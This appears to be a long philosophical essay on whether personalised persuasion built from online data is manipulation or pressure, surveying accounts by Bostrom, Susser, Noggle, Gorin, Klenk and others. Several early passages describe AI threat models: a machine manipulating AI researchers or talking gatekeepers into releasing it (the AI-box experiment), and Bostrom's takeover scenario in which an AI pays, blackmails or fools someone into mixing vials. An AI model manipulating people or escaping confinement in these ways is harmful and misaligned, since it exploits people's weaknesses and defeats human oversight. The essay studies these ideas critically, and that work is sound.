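# Personalised Persuasion from Online Data: Social Manipulation or Targeted Pressure, and Whether It Needs General Intelligence

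## Where the question comes from and what it asks

Personalised persuasion means choosing the content, timing or style of a message based on what the sender knows about the individual recipient. People have always done it. A car salesman who remembers that a customer has just had twins won't show her a two-seater. Online searches, purchases and posts now leave a record that a computer can scan for signs of what a person wants or fears, and the same computer can then write the message. Philosophers, lawyers and AI safety researchers have asked whether a system that did both would be manipulating people. AI safety researchers have also asked how intelligent it would have to be to do this better than humans.

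Most of the problem appears in a short exchange between two strangers in 2014. That autumn the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), announced in *MIRI's September Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2014). Katja Grace led the group on the forum LessWrong, following the plan she set out in *Superintelligence reading group* (2014) to cover about half a chapter a week. In early November the group reached chapter 6, on the powers a very intelligent machine might have.

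### The exchange

Commenters on Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014) were discussing which abilities would let an AI grow more powerful. One suggested that a system with extraordinary social skill could get human AI researchers to help it. Another could not imagine what such skill would look like, so people offered examples. One was the British illusionist Derren Brown, though someone objected that he does magic tricks. Others were successful orators and demagogues, and the hero of a science-fiction novel who makes everyone he meets part of his schemes.

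Then a commenter described something rather different, a system that would examine a reasonable amount of information about one person, probably internet activity and possibly video surveillance. It would then work out what, if anything, it could tell that person to get them to do something that served its goals. The commenter cited the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person plays a confined AI and tries, over text chat, to persuade another, who plays its keeper, to release it. The commenter didn't say how many people such a system could influence, or how strongly.

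The respondent disagreed that this is social manipulation, describing it as finding the individual's "pain and pleasure points" and applying the proper amount of pressure, with "nothing social about that". The respondent also asked whether an AI could do this at the level of a superpower without being superintelligent, and reached no conclusion. Such a system could probably be called a narrow AI, but the ability might require so much general intelligence that any system with it would already be a general AI.

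After that the thread drifted to the Soviet Union's attempts to influence the West, and two people disagreed about whether those had achieved anything.

The two commenters disagreed about what to call the same imagined machine. Their exchange is useful because both descriptions fit it, though none of this is evidence about what machines can do. A fear, craving, insecurity or attachment through which a particular person is easily moved (a pressure point, from here on) is the kind of thing a study of that person's internet activity would turn up, and the first commenter had in mind a message built around it.

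### What Bostrom meant by social manipulation

The phrase "social manipulation" comes from *Superintelligence*, by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He was asking whether a superintelligent machine could take control of the world if that were its goal, and he needed a way to describe its abilities. He decided against using IQ. If we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might be a set of special-purpose algorithms that solve test questions very well and do little else. He instead listed six strategically important tasks, including social manipulation, and said that a system that "sufficiently excels" at one of them has the corresponding superpower.

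| Superpower | Skills it draws on | What a system could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving cognition | Raise its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reach distant goals, overcome intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Social and psychological modelling, manipulation, rhetoric, persuasion | Recruit human support, talk gatekeepers into releasing it, persuade states and organisations to adopt a course of action |
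| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Seize computing power, money and infrastructure, escape confinement |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies | Create military force and surveillance, colonise space |
| Economic productivity | Skills for productive intellectual work | Earn wealth that buys influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom includes both persuasion and manipulation here among the skills that make up social manipulation, and he does not say how the two differ. He did not need to, since he was asking what would work. In one takeover scenario in the chapter, which he credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI has to find at least one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing some vials that arrive by courier. These are very different things to do to a person, but any of them gets the vials mixed, so the difference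 matters little for Bostrom's purpose. This step does not require a superpower, since Bostrom remarks that talking a gullible internet user through simple instructions is a skill people display every day all over the world.

In the preceding chapter, he also imagines a power so far ahead technologically that it gets other nations to lay down their arms by persuading most of their citizens, through an extremely well designed campaign of advertising and propaganda. He doubts there would be a cogent moral objection if the aim were to benefit everybody, for instance by replacing arms races with a fair world government. I suspect many philosophers of manipulation would want to know more about the campaign before agreeing.

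According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target has few if any defenders, so good intentions would not settle whether manipulation is wrong.

In the book, "super" is a comparative term, and what the system is compared with depends on the superpower. For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, Bostrom compares it with other agents, "such as strategic rivals, influence targets, or computer security experts". For the remaining three he sets a much higher standard, requiring the system to substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. Grace's summary applies that higher standard to all six. The discrepancy matters here because a system could be far more skilled at influence than the people it talks to without surpassing all human persuaders combined.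 Bostrom himself blurs the distinction when he concludes that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time, which follows from the higher standard but not obviously from the lower one.

He also thought that some superpowers would lead to others. A system that could strategize and manipulate people well enough could use those abilities to acquire the rest. The participant who mentioned AI researchers had roughly this in mind.

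Bostrom, much like the undecided reply in the reading group, does not settle whether a machine could have one superpower without general intelligence. He writes that creating a machine with any of the six superpowers "appears to be an AI-complete problem", meaning that it is about as hard as building a machine with human-level general intelligence. Yet he can conceive of a specialised engineering AI that designs molecular machinery superbly but has no other skills. He then doubts even this case, because such an AI might need a wide range of faculties to interpret its users' requests and cope with unexpected failures. He gives no similar example of a machine that is good only at manipulating people.

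### Three questions that the exchange runs together

The question is whether such influence is manipulation or mere pressure, but this may be a false contrast, since some philosophers treat pressure as a form of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia opens with ten tactics that people commonly call manipulation. One is to focus someone's attention on an aspect of a choice that they fear and then heighten the fear, which is nearly the same as pressing on a pain point. Even the sceptical commenter, who denied that the system would be engaged in social manipulation, went on to mention its "psychological manipulation abilities", so the objection seems to have been to the word "social".

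The word "social" in "social manipulation" might describe the means, such as an understanding of how people deal with one another, or the target, a group or a whole society rather than one person. People in the thread mentioned demagogues and the Soviet Union, which suggests the second reading, though nobody there said so explicitly.

We can't say whether superhuman persuasion requires general intelligence until we define "superhuman". It could mean persuading better than the average person, better than professionals, or better than any human ever could, and the commenters did not say which they meant. The answer also does not depend on what we call the influence. A simple program might manipulate people by finding their weak points through trial and error, while a system with very broad intelligence might only give good reasons.

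### The terms

*Rational persuasion* is influencing someone by giving reasons or evidence that they can weigh for themselves. For example, a friend might show you two electricity bills side by side to get you to change supplier. *Coercion* is getting someone to act by a threat or force so strong that they have no reasonable alternative. The standard example, which appears in Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, is a gunman who tells a passer-by to hand over his wallet or be shot.

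*Pressure* lies between rational persuasion and coercion. It makes a choice more unpleasant or more tempting. A teenager who nags for a new phone makes refusal tiresome, but the parent can still refuse. *Manipulation* is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. Its exact definition is disputed. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, calls it pervasive but not well understood, and Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, says that distinguishing it from persuasion, coercion and physical force is both important and difficult.

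A *profile* is the set of traits, states and habits inferred about a person from their data. A supermarket that sees nappies and formula milk on a shopper's loyalty card record can guess that she has a baby, and perhaps that she is short of sleep.

A *narrow system* performs well on one kind of task and cannot transfer that skill to others. A satellite navigator can find the quickest route across a city but cannot help its user plan a conversation. *General intelligence* is the ability to learn, reason and plan across most tasks that humans can do; Bostrom's definition also includes common sense. A nurse who moves abroad uses it to learn, within a year, the language, the routines of a new ward, the tax forms and how to handle a difficult landlord.

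The same personal data can be used for different kinds of influence, so the use of such data does not by itself determine which kind a person has met. Suppose a program infers from a man's late-night searches and missed payments that he is frightened about debt. Three programs could then use this profile in different ways. One shows him an honest comparison of ways to consolidate his loans. Another sends him an expensive offer at two in the morning, with a countdown clock. A third threatens to tell his employer.

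### Why the answers matter

Saying that someone manipulated another person is usually a criticism, and medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. The consequences of coercion are clearer. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that it invalidates consent and that the coerced person is normally less blameworthy for what they do, or not blameworthy at all. So if the man in debt signs because of the threat, his consent is invalid, but if he signs after reading the honest comparison, the decision is his own. The countdown at two in the morning is harder to judge, and calling it "only pressure" does not settle whether he has a complaint.

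Another question is who to blame when nobody chose the influence deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers an algorithm that tries different content and notifications on users and keeps whatever increases some behaviour, such as buying a product. It could come to influence users in ways we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them deliberately. Some philosophers would say that manipulation requires no intention, others that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense. Another option is to hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care to prevent it.

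Lawmakers face a similar problem, with less freedom to leave it unresolved. A rule against hidden influence would miss a lender who openly presses on a customer's fears, and a rule against all pressure would cover ordinary discounts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, proposes a legal right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for this. Even an approximate definition has to settle whether pressing on someone's weak points counts as manipulation. The word "social" also matters in practice, because a rule aimed at mass propaganda may not cover a private message written for one person.

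Whether manipulation requires general intelligence affects when the danger could arrive. If a narrow system can manipulate people better than skilled humans can, the danger could arrive well before general AI, and from companies that hold a great deal of personal data but are not trying to build general AI. Precautions that begin only when a system shows broad competence would then come too late. If the ability does require general intelligence, it should arrive alongside the other powers on Bostrom's list, and precautions against those powers would also address much of the danger from manipulation. In his main takeover scenario, the machine first improves its own intelligence and then persuades its gatekeepers. The reading-group participant imagined the opposite order, in which a system first wins over AI researchers and becomes more intelligent as a result.

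## Manipulation as hidden influence, trickery or bad reasons

The man in debt may have a complaint about how he came to sign, even though the lender with the countdown clock didn't force him and every line of the offer may be true. Perhaps he didn't know what was influencing him, hardly thought about the offer, or had an exaggerated fear of what would happen if he waited. Philosophers have built definitions of manipulation around faults like these, and they test the definitions against cases.

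### Hidden influence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits an early definition of manipulation as covert influence to the political theorist Alan Ware. In his 1981 account, the target does not know, or does not understand, how someone is influencing her. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, developed the idea with personal data in mind. They define manipulation as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities", and online manipulation as doing this with information technology. They set a fairly high standard for "covertly": the person is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

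Nearly everybody shares some of these vulnerabilities, such as anchoring, the tendency to judge a price against the first number they encounter. Others are particular to an individual. Susser and colleagues list fears, anxieties, hopes, desires, and physical and economic circumstances, nearly all of which could be used to pressure someone. They cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which said the company could tell from posts and pictures when young people felt anxious, stupid or useless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at teenagers but did not deny that it could.

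The account clearly separates manipulation from reasoning and threats, which are usually open. We tend to discover manipulation only afterwards, if at all, and then, as Susser and colleagues put it, we feel played. The account also explains why concealment matters. We can usually notice what influences us and allow for it, as a shopper does when she knows she is hungry, but we can't allow for an influence that is hidden from us.

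Nagging and guilt trips are an obvious problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. A mother who sighs down the phone that she will be alone again at Christmas hides little. Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the person has tried to influence someone covertly and failed to conceal it. Someone who does this a lot is manipulative, because she often attempts to manipulate, but strictly speaking she succeeds only when her target is unaware of it. Suppose the son sees what his mother is doing, feels guilty anyway and drives four hours to visit her. The account then awkwardly implies that her manipulation failed, even though she got what she wanted by the method she chose.

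Targeted advertising raises the same difficulty. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that people complain of manipulation when they see advertisements for camping gear just after watching an outdoor documentary. If manipulation is hidden by definition, these people are misusing the word, because they noticed the influence. One answer they offer to defenders of this definition is that a person can know in the abstract that Facebook steers him but lose sight of it while scrolling. A person may also know that advertisers profile people but have no idea that he received a particular email because he missed a payment.

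Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield focus on hidden intentions rather than hidden influence. Belohrad, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from her real ones. Whitfield (2020), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, treats an attempt to change what someone wants or does as manipulation if the method makes the influencer's intentions obscure and deniable. One of his cases is a lobbying organisation that prints its marketing to look like a utility bill. The recipient sees the envelope but mistakes its purpose.

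This helps with some guilt trips, since the mother can protest that she was only mentioning Christmas, but it doesn't help much with the nagging teenager. Whitfield requires only that the influencer could plausibly deny the intention, but the Encyclopedia doubts that nagging needs even this deniability to work or to count as manipulation.

### Bypassing or perverting reason

Other definitions concern what happens to the target's reasoning, whether or not she knows about it. Taken literally, "bypassing reason" means getting a result without the target's reasoning playing any part. The usual example is subliminal advertising, though it probably doesn't work the way people imagine. Eric Cave describes a subtler kind of influence, which he calls motive manipulation, that works through a person's unconscious motives instead of her conscious concerns. In an example of his that Gorin (2014) discusses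 in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, someone has grudgingly agreed to go to a play. Halfway there, he triggers his companion's half-buried compulsion to check the stove, so she turns for home and they miss the play.

Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation is like this. A general definition that required it would leave out nearly everything, because none of the ten tactics listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia bypasses the target's reasoning completely.

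Joseph Raz's formulation is looser. He writes that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This seems right about the man in debt, since the countdown clock removes no loan from the market but may change how he chooses among them. But it is hard to say what perverts a decision. If any non-rational influence does, then health campaigners manipulate smokers by showing them frightening pictures of harms they already know about, and a job candidate manipulates an interviewer by wearing a good suit. Many emotional appeals are rational, but to exempt those we would need to know which ones they are, and that is more or less the question we started with.

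Gorin attacks all of these accounts by rejecting the view, which he considers dominant, that manipulation must either bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. He imagines a presidential candidate, Jones, who is very sceptical about God but quotes Scripture at his rallies to win over religious conservatives. Jones depends on his listeners' ability to reason rather than bypassing it, because he needs them to infer that he is like them and to treat this as a reason to vote for him, although it is only an apparent reason.

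The natural reply is that Jones subverts their reasoning, since they would probably vote differently if they knew more. Gorin then considers different meanings of "subvert". It might mean creating a state of mind that interferes with thinking, as officials do when they frighten the public before introducing a security bill. But in another of his cases, a doctor only uses a weakness that was already in his patient's reasoning. The patient, who is ninety, wants a treatment that the doctor thinks futile. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 per cent of patients don't survive it, when he could have said that 90 per cent do, and she declines the treatment.

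Perhaps, then, to subvert someone's reasoning is to stop it from serving their own ends, as the doctor does. Gorin gives a counterexample. Jacques believes that life would be meaningless and not worth continuing without God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, gives him the best arguments for atheism he can find, and Jacques, after calm reflection, kills himself. James manipulated Jacques even though Jacques's reasoning worked well by his own standards.

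### Trickery

Jacques arguably acted on a bad reason, however carefully he reached it. Trickery accounts start from this idea. They hold that a manipulator leads the target into a faulty mental state, as a liar does with beliefs. In a 1996 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, Robert Noggle extended this to desires and emotions. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions each have norms or ideals, and manipulative action is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also go wrong, when a person focuses on something that matters less to the choice at hand.

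Claudia Mills similarly holds that a manipulator tries to change people's beliefs and desires with bad reasons or faulty arguments that he knows are bad but presents as good. Anne Barnhill keeps Noggle's ideals but adds that the influence is direct and that it makes a person fall short of those ideals in a way that is typically, or probably, against that person's self-interest.

The standard illustration is Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful. Iago plants a false belief and also feeds suspicion and jealousy out of proportion to the evidence. Noggle's account also applies to messages that contain no falsehood. On this account, the lender can manipulate the man by printing the monthly payment in large type and the total cost in small type, so that he reads two true figures but thinks mostly about the less important one.

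These philosophers disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle and Mills think the manipulator's own do, just as a liar has to say what he himself believes is false. Jason Hanna thinks the fault must be objective. If the lender sincerely thinks that panic is the right response to debt, then on Noggle's account he tricks nobody by spreading panic, but on Hanna's he may well be tricking people.

Some familiar tactics seem to involve no faulty state. Peer pressure and emotional blackmail are the clearest examples, and many philosophers treat them as a separate, pressure-based kind of manipulation. The philosopher Michael Klenk describes a different sort of case in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. A school cafeteria manager knows that position affects what children eat and arranges the food to promote the healthy dishes. He wants the children to eat well, but he isn't trying to give them a mistaken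 belief or a misplaced feeling about salad, and he would presumably be just as pleased if they chose it for excellent reasons.

Gorin's deeper objection starts from Mills's own description of a manipulator as someone who treats reasons as causal levers and cares only whether they work. A good reason can work as well as a bad one, or better, and such a person will use whichever works better. Suppose someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. He spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. If you later read his diary, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you, even though everything he told you was to your benefit.

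Gorin's other case is a presidential candidate, Green, who cares only about global warming. She knows she can't win on that issue, so she takes up whatever other policies the polls favour and argues for them persuasively. Gorin lets us suppose that these policies are the right ones. In Gorin's view, her voters have good reasons and act on them, but she has still manipulated them.

Both of these people conceal what they are after. Belohrad could therefore cite both cases in support of the hidden-intentions view, and someone who finds them persuasive might be reacting more to the secrecy than to the use of reasons as tools. Still, the cases seem to show that a sound argument can be part of a manipulative scheme.

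### Failing to track reasons

In later work, Gorin characterises manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that it need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality. Influence tracks reasons, roughly, when it varies with them. Green's speeches vary with the polls instead. She would have argued for worse policies if the public had preferred them, so the voters got good arguments by luck.

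Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out, focuses instead on the target's efforts to work out what they have reason to do and to act on it. The manipulator intentionally interferes with those efforts, so that the target either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Renzo insists that manipulation uses a person's ability to decide for herself rather than switching it off. He thinks this explains what is wrong with manipulation, since that ability is used for the manipulator's own chosen ends. He thinks the same is true of manipulating people for their own good, because the manipulator still imposes an end on them.

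Renzo's definition fits the case of Jones and his Scripture well. Green's case is harder to fit, because she doesn't seem to want her voters to reason badly. Renzo might reply that they voted without knowing what mattered most about her, and most of them oppose the environmental policies she goes on to implement.

The Encyclopedia objects that there are many notions of a reason, including subjective, objective, moral and prudential ones, and these accounts don't settle which ones count. This problem is quite serious in the case of the man in debt. Suppose the loan cuts his monthly payment, so that he can pay this month's rent, but costs him more over ten years. He has a reason to take it and a reason not to. A letter that makes him think about the rent helps him respond to the first reason and distracts him from the second. Until we know how to weigh the two, we can't say whether the lender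 has made him fall short.

### Manipulation without intention

Most of these definitions contain a word such as "intentionally", "attempt" or "deliberately". Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* opens with a character who clearly acts intentionally, the android Ava in the 2014 film *Ex Machina*. She feigns love for an engineer so that he will help her escape from her creator, and then leaves him to die. The definitions are harder to apply to a program that keeps whatever gets the most clicks, because it has no plan, even if it ends up frightening its users every night.

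Such a program arguably can't manipulate anyone. Marcia Baron asks us to imagine an apology: I'm so sorry I manipulated you, I didn't mean to, I had no idea I was doing it. Jongepier and Klenk explain that she takes the oddness of this apology to show that manipulators must be able to form intentions. They add that manipulation always seems to be a reason for praise or blame, which we usually reserve for beings that can form intentions. On this view, the program is an instrument, and the people who run it do any manipulating.

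On Baron's account, a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what the manipulator wants and be reckless about the means. The manipulator need not be aware of having this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who showers extravagant gifts on relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and that seems to be their purpose, but Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Small children also manipulate before they can form very complicated plans. These cases, collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia, suggest that manipulation doesn't require a conscious or elaborate intention. They don't show that the program can manipulate, since Joan and the children do at least want something.

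Klenk (2024) goes further in *Rethinking Manipulation* and defines manipulation by what it lacks. On his account, influence directed at a goal is manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons to the target doesn't explain why those means were used. Elsewhere he compares manipulation to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which, unlike lying, is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. He also defines the aim of an influence by its function rather than by the influencer's intention. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of locking customers in, and this explains its design even if no single employee intended it.

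His example of a machine is YouTube's "watch next" system, which picks videos that serve its goal, regardless of whether they give the viewer any reason to watch. So it can manipulate, and we can tell this without examining its designers' motives. The same definition covers the nagging teenager, the cafeteria manager and Green, who choose their methods because those methods work.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls this fault negligence and tries to make it precise with two conditions. The influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the target, and the method would reveal reasons if the influencer chose it. An influencer who violates either condition manipulates. The "watch next" system fails the first condition, because it would have offered the same video whether or not there was any reason to watch it.

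Klenk uses an imaginary Mr Spock, whom one can influence only through written proofs, to justify adding the requirement that the chosen method would reveal reasons. Proofs always reveal reasons, so the other condition on its own would make it impossible to manipulate Spock, which Klenk thinks is wrong. But the addition doesn't seem to help, because someone who sends Spock a proof for selfish purposes still reveals reasons and so satisfies both conditions. The wording in *Rethinking Manipulation* works better here, since it makes the answer depend on why the person sent the proof.

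The more serious worry is that too much will count as manipulation. Klenk himself says that avoiding an overly broad classification of generative AI systems as manipulative remains a key challenge. His account also implies that parents quite often manipulate their young children, and lovers each other. He accepts this because he thinks manipulation is wrong only where the context calls for persuasion. That is consistent, but it means that calling something manipulation is not much of a criticism, and we still have to find out what is wrong with it.

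"Revealing reasons" is also unclear. Klenk explains it as helping a person to act on reasons because she recognises them, and he allows that a picture or a display of emotion can do this. He grants that the ideal needs to be specified in more detail. In his example of an innocent advertiser, a marketer puts up a poster that lists the real benefits of a new medicine. He says she need not care about the ends of everyone who passes by to avoid manipulating them. But if she had tried ten posters and kept this one because it sold the most, its power to sell would explain her choice, and she would seem to be manipulating people who had read only relevant facts. Klenk could accept that, as he does for Green, though readers who find Green manipulative may not feel the same about the poster.

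### A true message, open or concealed

Finally, suppose the lender sends the man in debt a truthful letter offering a loan that would save him money. In one version, the lender begins by telling him that he is receiving it because of his missed payments and late-night searches, and that the wording was chosen to suit someone who worries about debt. In the other, the lender leaves this out, and the man assumes that everybody gets the same letter.

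| Account | The lender discloses the tailoring | The lender conceals the tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if it exploits a vulnerability and he could not easily find out |
| Hidden intentions | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, unless the letter poses as neutral advice |
| Bypassing or perverting reason | No bypassing; perversion only if fear distorts his decision | The same, though he is less able to correct for the fear |
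| Trickery | Only if the lender tries to exaggerate his fear or misdirect his attention | The same, or if the lender wants him to believe that everybody gets the letter |
| Failure to track reasons | Only if the letter is meant to make him respond badly to his reasons | The same |
| Indifference | Depends on why the lender chose this wording | The same |

Only Ware treats concealment as enough for manipulation, requiring just that the target fail to understand the influence. Susser and colleagues also require the lender to exploit a vulnerability. They would call it manipulation if the program used the man's data to find the hour when he is least able to say no. Using the data only to leave out mortgages and car loans he has no use for wouldn't qualify, because the influence would be hidden but wouldn't exploit a vulnerability.

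Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. A similar question for the concealed letter is what the man would do if the lender told him how it came to be written. If he would still take the loan, since it does save him money, the concealment made little difference to his decision. It did make a difference if he would feel that the lender had been watching for a weak moment and would put the letter aside until the morning.

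For Klenk, even the open and truthful letter may be manipulative. A program that tried a thousand wordings and kept the one that brought in the most signatures did not choose that wording to show anyone a reason to sign. It might have kept an honest comparison of costs because people in debt respond well to those, and with different customers it would have kept a threat of ruin.

Openness also protects the man less than one might hope. Before starting the clock, the lender could tell him exactly what it knows and admit that the clock is there to hurry him. He would fully understand the influence, but he might still sign because he could not stand to watch the clock run down.

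## Pressure, and when playing on weak points is manipulation

Several philosophers think that pressuring people is one of the main ways of manipulating them. The man who signed because he could not stand to watch the clock run down knew exactly what the lender was doing. If he complained, the lender would probably say that it was only pressure, not manipulation, much as the sceptical commenter in the 2014 reading group did about the imagined machine.

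### Pressure short of coercion

One of the earliest philosophical accounts of manipulation is in a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but she feels intimidated and takes it to stay on good terms with him. Faden, Beauchamp and King call cases like this, between persuasion and coercion, manipulation. The doctor hasn't coerced the patient because she could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, though it would be awkward.

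Joel Feinberg similarly arranges ways of getting people to act on a spectrum of force, from compulsion to simple requests. He puts manipulation on the milder side, next to persuasion. For Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, influence becomes manipulative when someone stops trying in good faith to convince another person and instead applies calculated pressure to "what he presumes to be the manipulable features" of that person's motivation. This describes pressing on someone's pressure points very well. Kligman and Culver reserve "coercion" for incentives so strong that we couldn't expect any rational person to resist them.

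The Encyclopedia adds that most of these writers think pressure short of coercion is enough to make influence manipulative, and that other things, such as trickery, may be enough too. If they are right, the lender who says "it was only pressure" has more or less admitted to manipulation.

The claim can't be quite right, at least if pressure means anything that makes a choice more or less attractive, because library fines and shop sales would then count as pressure. Kligman and Culver avoid most of this trouble by requiring the influencer to act on some part of the other person's motivation, but then the amount of pressure matters less than where he applies it.

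Cohen argues more directly against treating manipulation as a middling amount of pressure, because it can involve more pressure than coercion does. In one case, a gang member stops you in an alley and threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes. In another, a rich man who likes to toy with people offers you a million dollars for them. You might well find the offer harder to refuse than the threat. Yet we would normally call the threat coercive and your consent to it invalid, but the offer at most manipulative and your consent to it valid.

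Cohen also points out that there are different ways to separate manipulation from coercion. We might draw the line where the pressure becomes irresistible or where responsibility passes to the person applying it, and these points can differ. For example, a gambler might find a free bet irresistible while everyone, including her, still holds her responsible for taking it.

### Aiming at a weakness

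In a 1978 paper, Joel Rudinow had already looked at where the pressure falls. Noggle quotes the paper's main story at length in *Manipulation in politics*. A man called Smith arrives at a psychiatric clinic after a fight with his wife and asks for a bed. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to admit him. Half an hour later he returns with some policemen, who have talked him down and suggest keeping him overnight, and he gets his bed. Rudinow has no doubt that Smith manipulated both the admitting officer and the policemen, although he fooled only the policemen.

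So manipulation can't consist only of deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Rudinow first suggests that people attempt to manipulate others by deceiving them, pressuring them, or playing on a supposed weakness. He then drops pressure from the list because he decides it is manipulative only when the manipulator directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist it. His final definition therefore includes only deception and playing on a weakness. The admitting officer's case fits this definition rather awkwardly, since Smith exploited the clinic's rules more than anything in her character. Noggle puts her case in a separate category, where the manipulator changes someone's situation instead of their state of mind.

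The word "supposed" matters because Rudinow is defining the attempt to manipulate. If a casino's software wrongly classifies a man as someone who drinks when lonely, and the casino sends him an offer designed for lonely drinkers, the casino has tried to manipulate him even though he has no such weakness and deletes the message.

The phrase "unable to resist" is more troublesome. For Kligman and Culver, coercion would move any rational person, whereas Rudinow's manipulators only need to move their particular target. A box of chocolates left open on a desk puts no pressure on most people, but a colleague on the third day of a diet may be unable to resist it.

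This is why individual targeting so often meets Rudinow's condition. A poster has to work on thousands of strangers, so its designer appeals mainly to widely shared desires. Someone with a profile of one woman can look for an appeal that would move her but not her neighbour, and for the hour when she is least able to refuse. Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), recalls the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which obtained the personal data of about 87 million Facebook users. According to a former employee, the firm aimed to build models that would exploit what it knew about people and "target their inner demons". The firm may not have been able to do this, but the aim as described is very close to Rudinow's definition.

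Taken literally, though, the condition would mean that almost no targeted advertising is manipulation, because most people who receive a tempting message ignore it. Even a gambler who resists two nights out of three could presumably have resisted on the third. It seems better to ask whether the weakness makes the pressure much harder to resist. Manipulation then comes in degrees, which Rudinow's wording doesn't suggest.

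Some individual targeting doesn't meet the condition even on this looser reading. Suppose a woman has had a winter coat in her online basket for a fortnight, and the shop emails her a 20 per cent discount. The shop has used her data to find something that pleases her, but wanting a warm coat in November isn't a weakness. The lower price is a real reason to buy, and she can compare it with other prices or decide to wear last year's coat. If the shop had noticed that she buys clothes she can't afford whenever a job application fails, and had sent the same email on the day of a rejection, it would have been playing on a weakness.

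A useful test is to imagine the person rested, calm and with time to think. The coat discount would appeal to her just as much then, but the email timed to the rejection would lose most of its effect, because its sender is relying on her being tired, upset or rushed.

### Pressure as a way of causing mistakes

Rudinow's definition covers both deceiving someone and playing on her weakness, and it isn't obvious why these should be the same kind of thing. Noggle (2020) proposes an answer in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically (from weakness of will), which means against her own judgement of what is best. Manipulators who use trickery or pressure are therefore both trying to get the target to make a mistake, either in what she believes or feels, in the case of trickery, or in what she chooses,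 in the case of pressure.

Noggle reaches this by elimination, in an argument that Cohen sets out. Suppose someone wants you to do something you would rather not do. He could offer a reward big enough to make it your best option, and you would be right to accept. He could instead coerce you by threatening a penalty so severe that doing it becomes your least bad option, and you would be right to give in. In the remaining case, manipulative pressure, the incentive isn't large enough to make doing it a good choice, but you overreact to the incentive and do what he wants.

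Suppose a woman believes that a night of online roulette leaves her £100 worse off, counting both the money she loses and how miserable she feels. By her own estimate, a gift of £150 would make playing worthwhile, but a free £10 bet wouldn't. She may still take the free bet if it appears on her screen at one in the morning, even though she knows she will regret it.

In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle develops this into the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. One psychological lever he discusses is our tendency to choose a lesser good over a greater one when the lesser one is immediately available. This fits personalised pressure well, because a profile can help someone find the moment when a small incentive will produce a large response. Michael Cholbi, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia,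 makes the related point that if resisting temptation wears people down, a manipulator can wait, or keep asking, until they form an intention that doesn't reflect what they value.

Cohen, who seems to be answering Noggle's earlier papers rather than the book, doubts that pressure has to cause a mistake to be manipulation. In one of his examples, you and your partner are discussing a family camping trip that you don't want to go on. Your partner asks the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. You correctly judge that going is now better than disappointing them. Cohen thinks your partner has manipulated you, even though you haven't been weak-willed or made any mistake.

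Noggle might reply that your partner, like Smith with the admitting officer, changed your situation without affecting your reasoning. This would save the definition by restricting it to direct influence on a person's mind. But your partner surely chose that moment because you find it so hard to disappoint your children, and this looks like an influence on your mind as well as your options.

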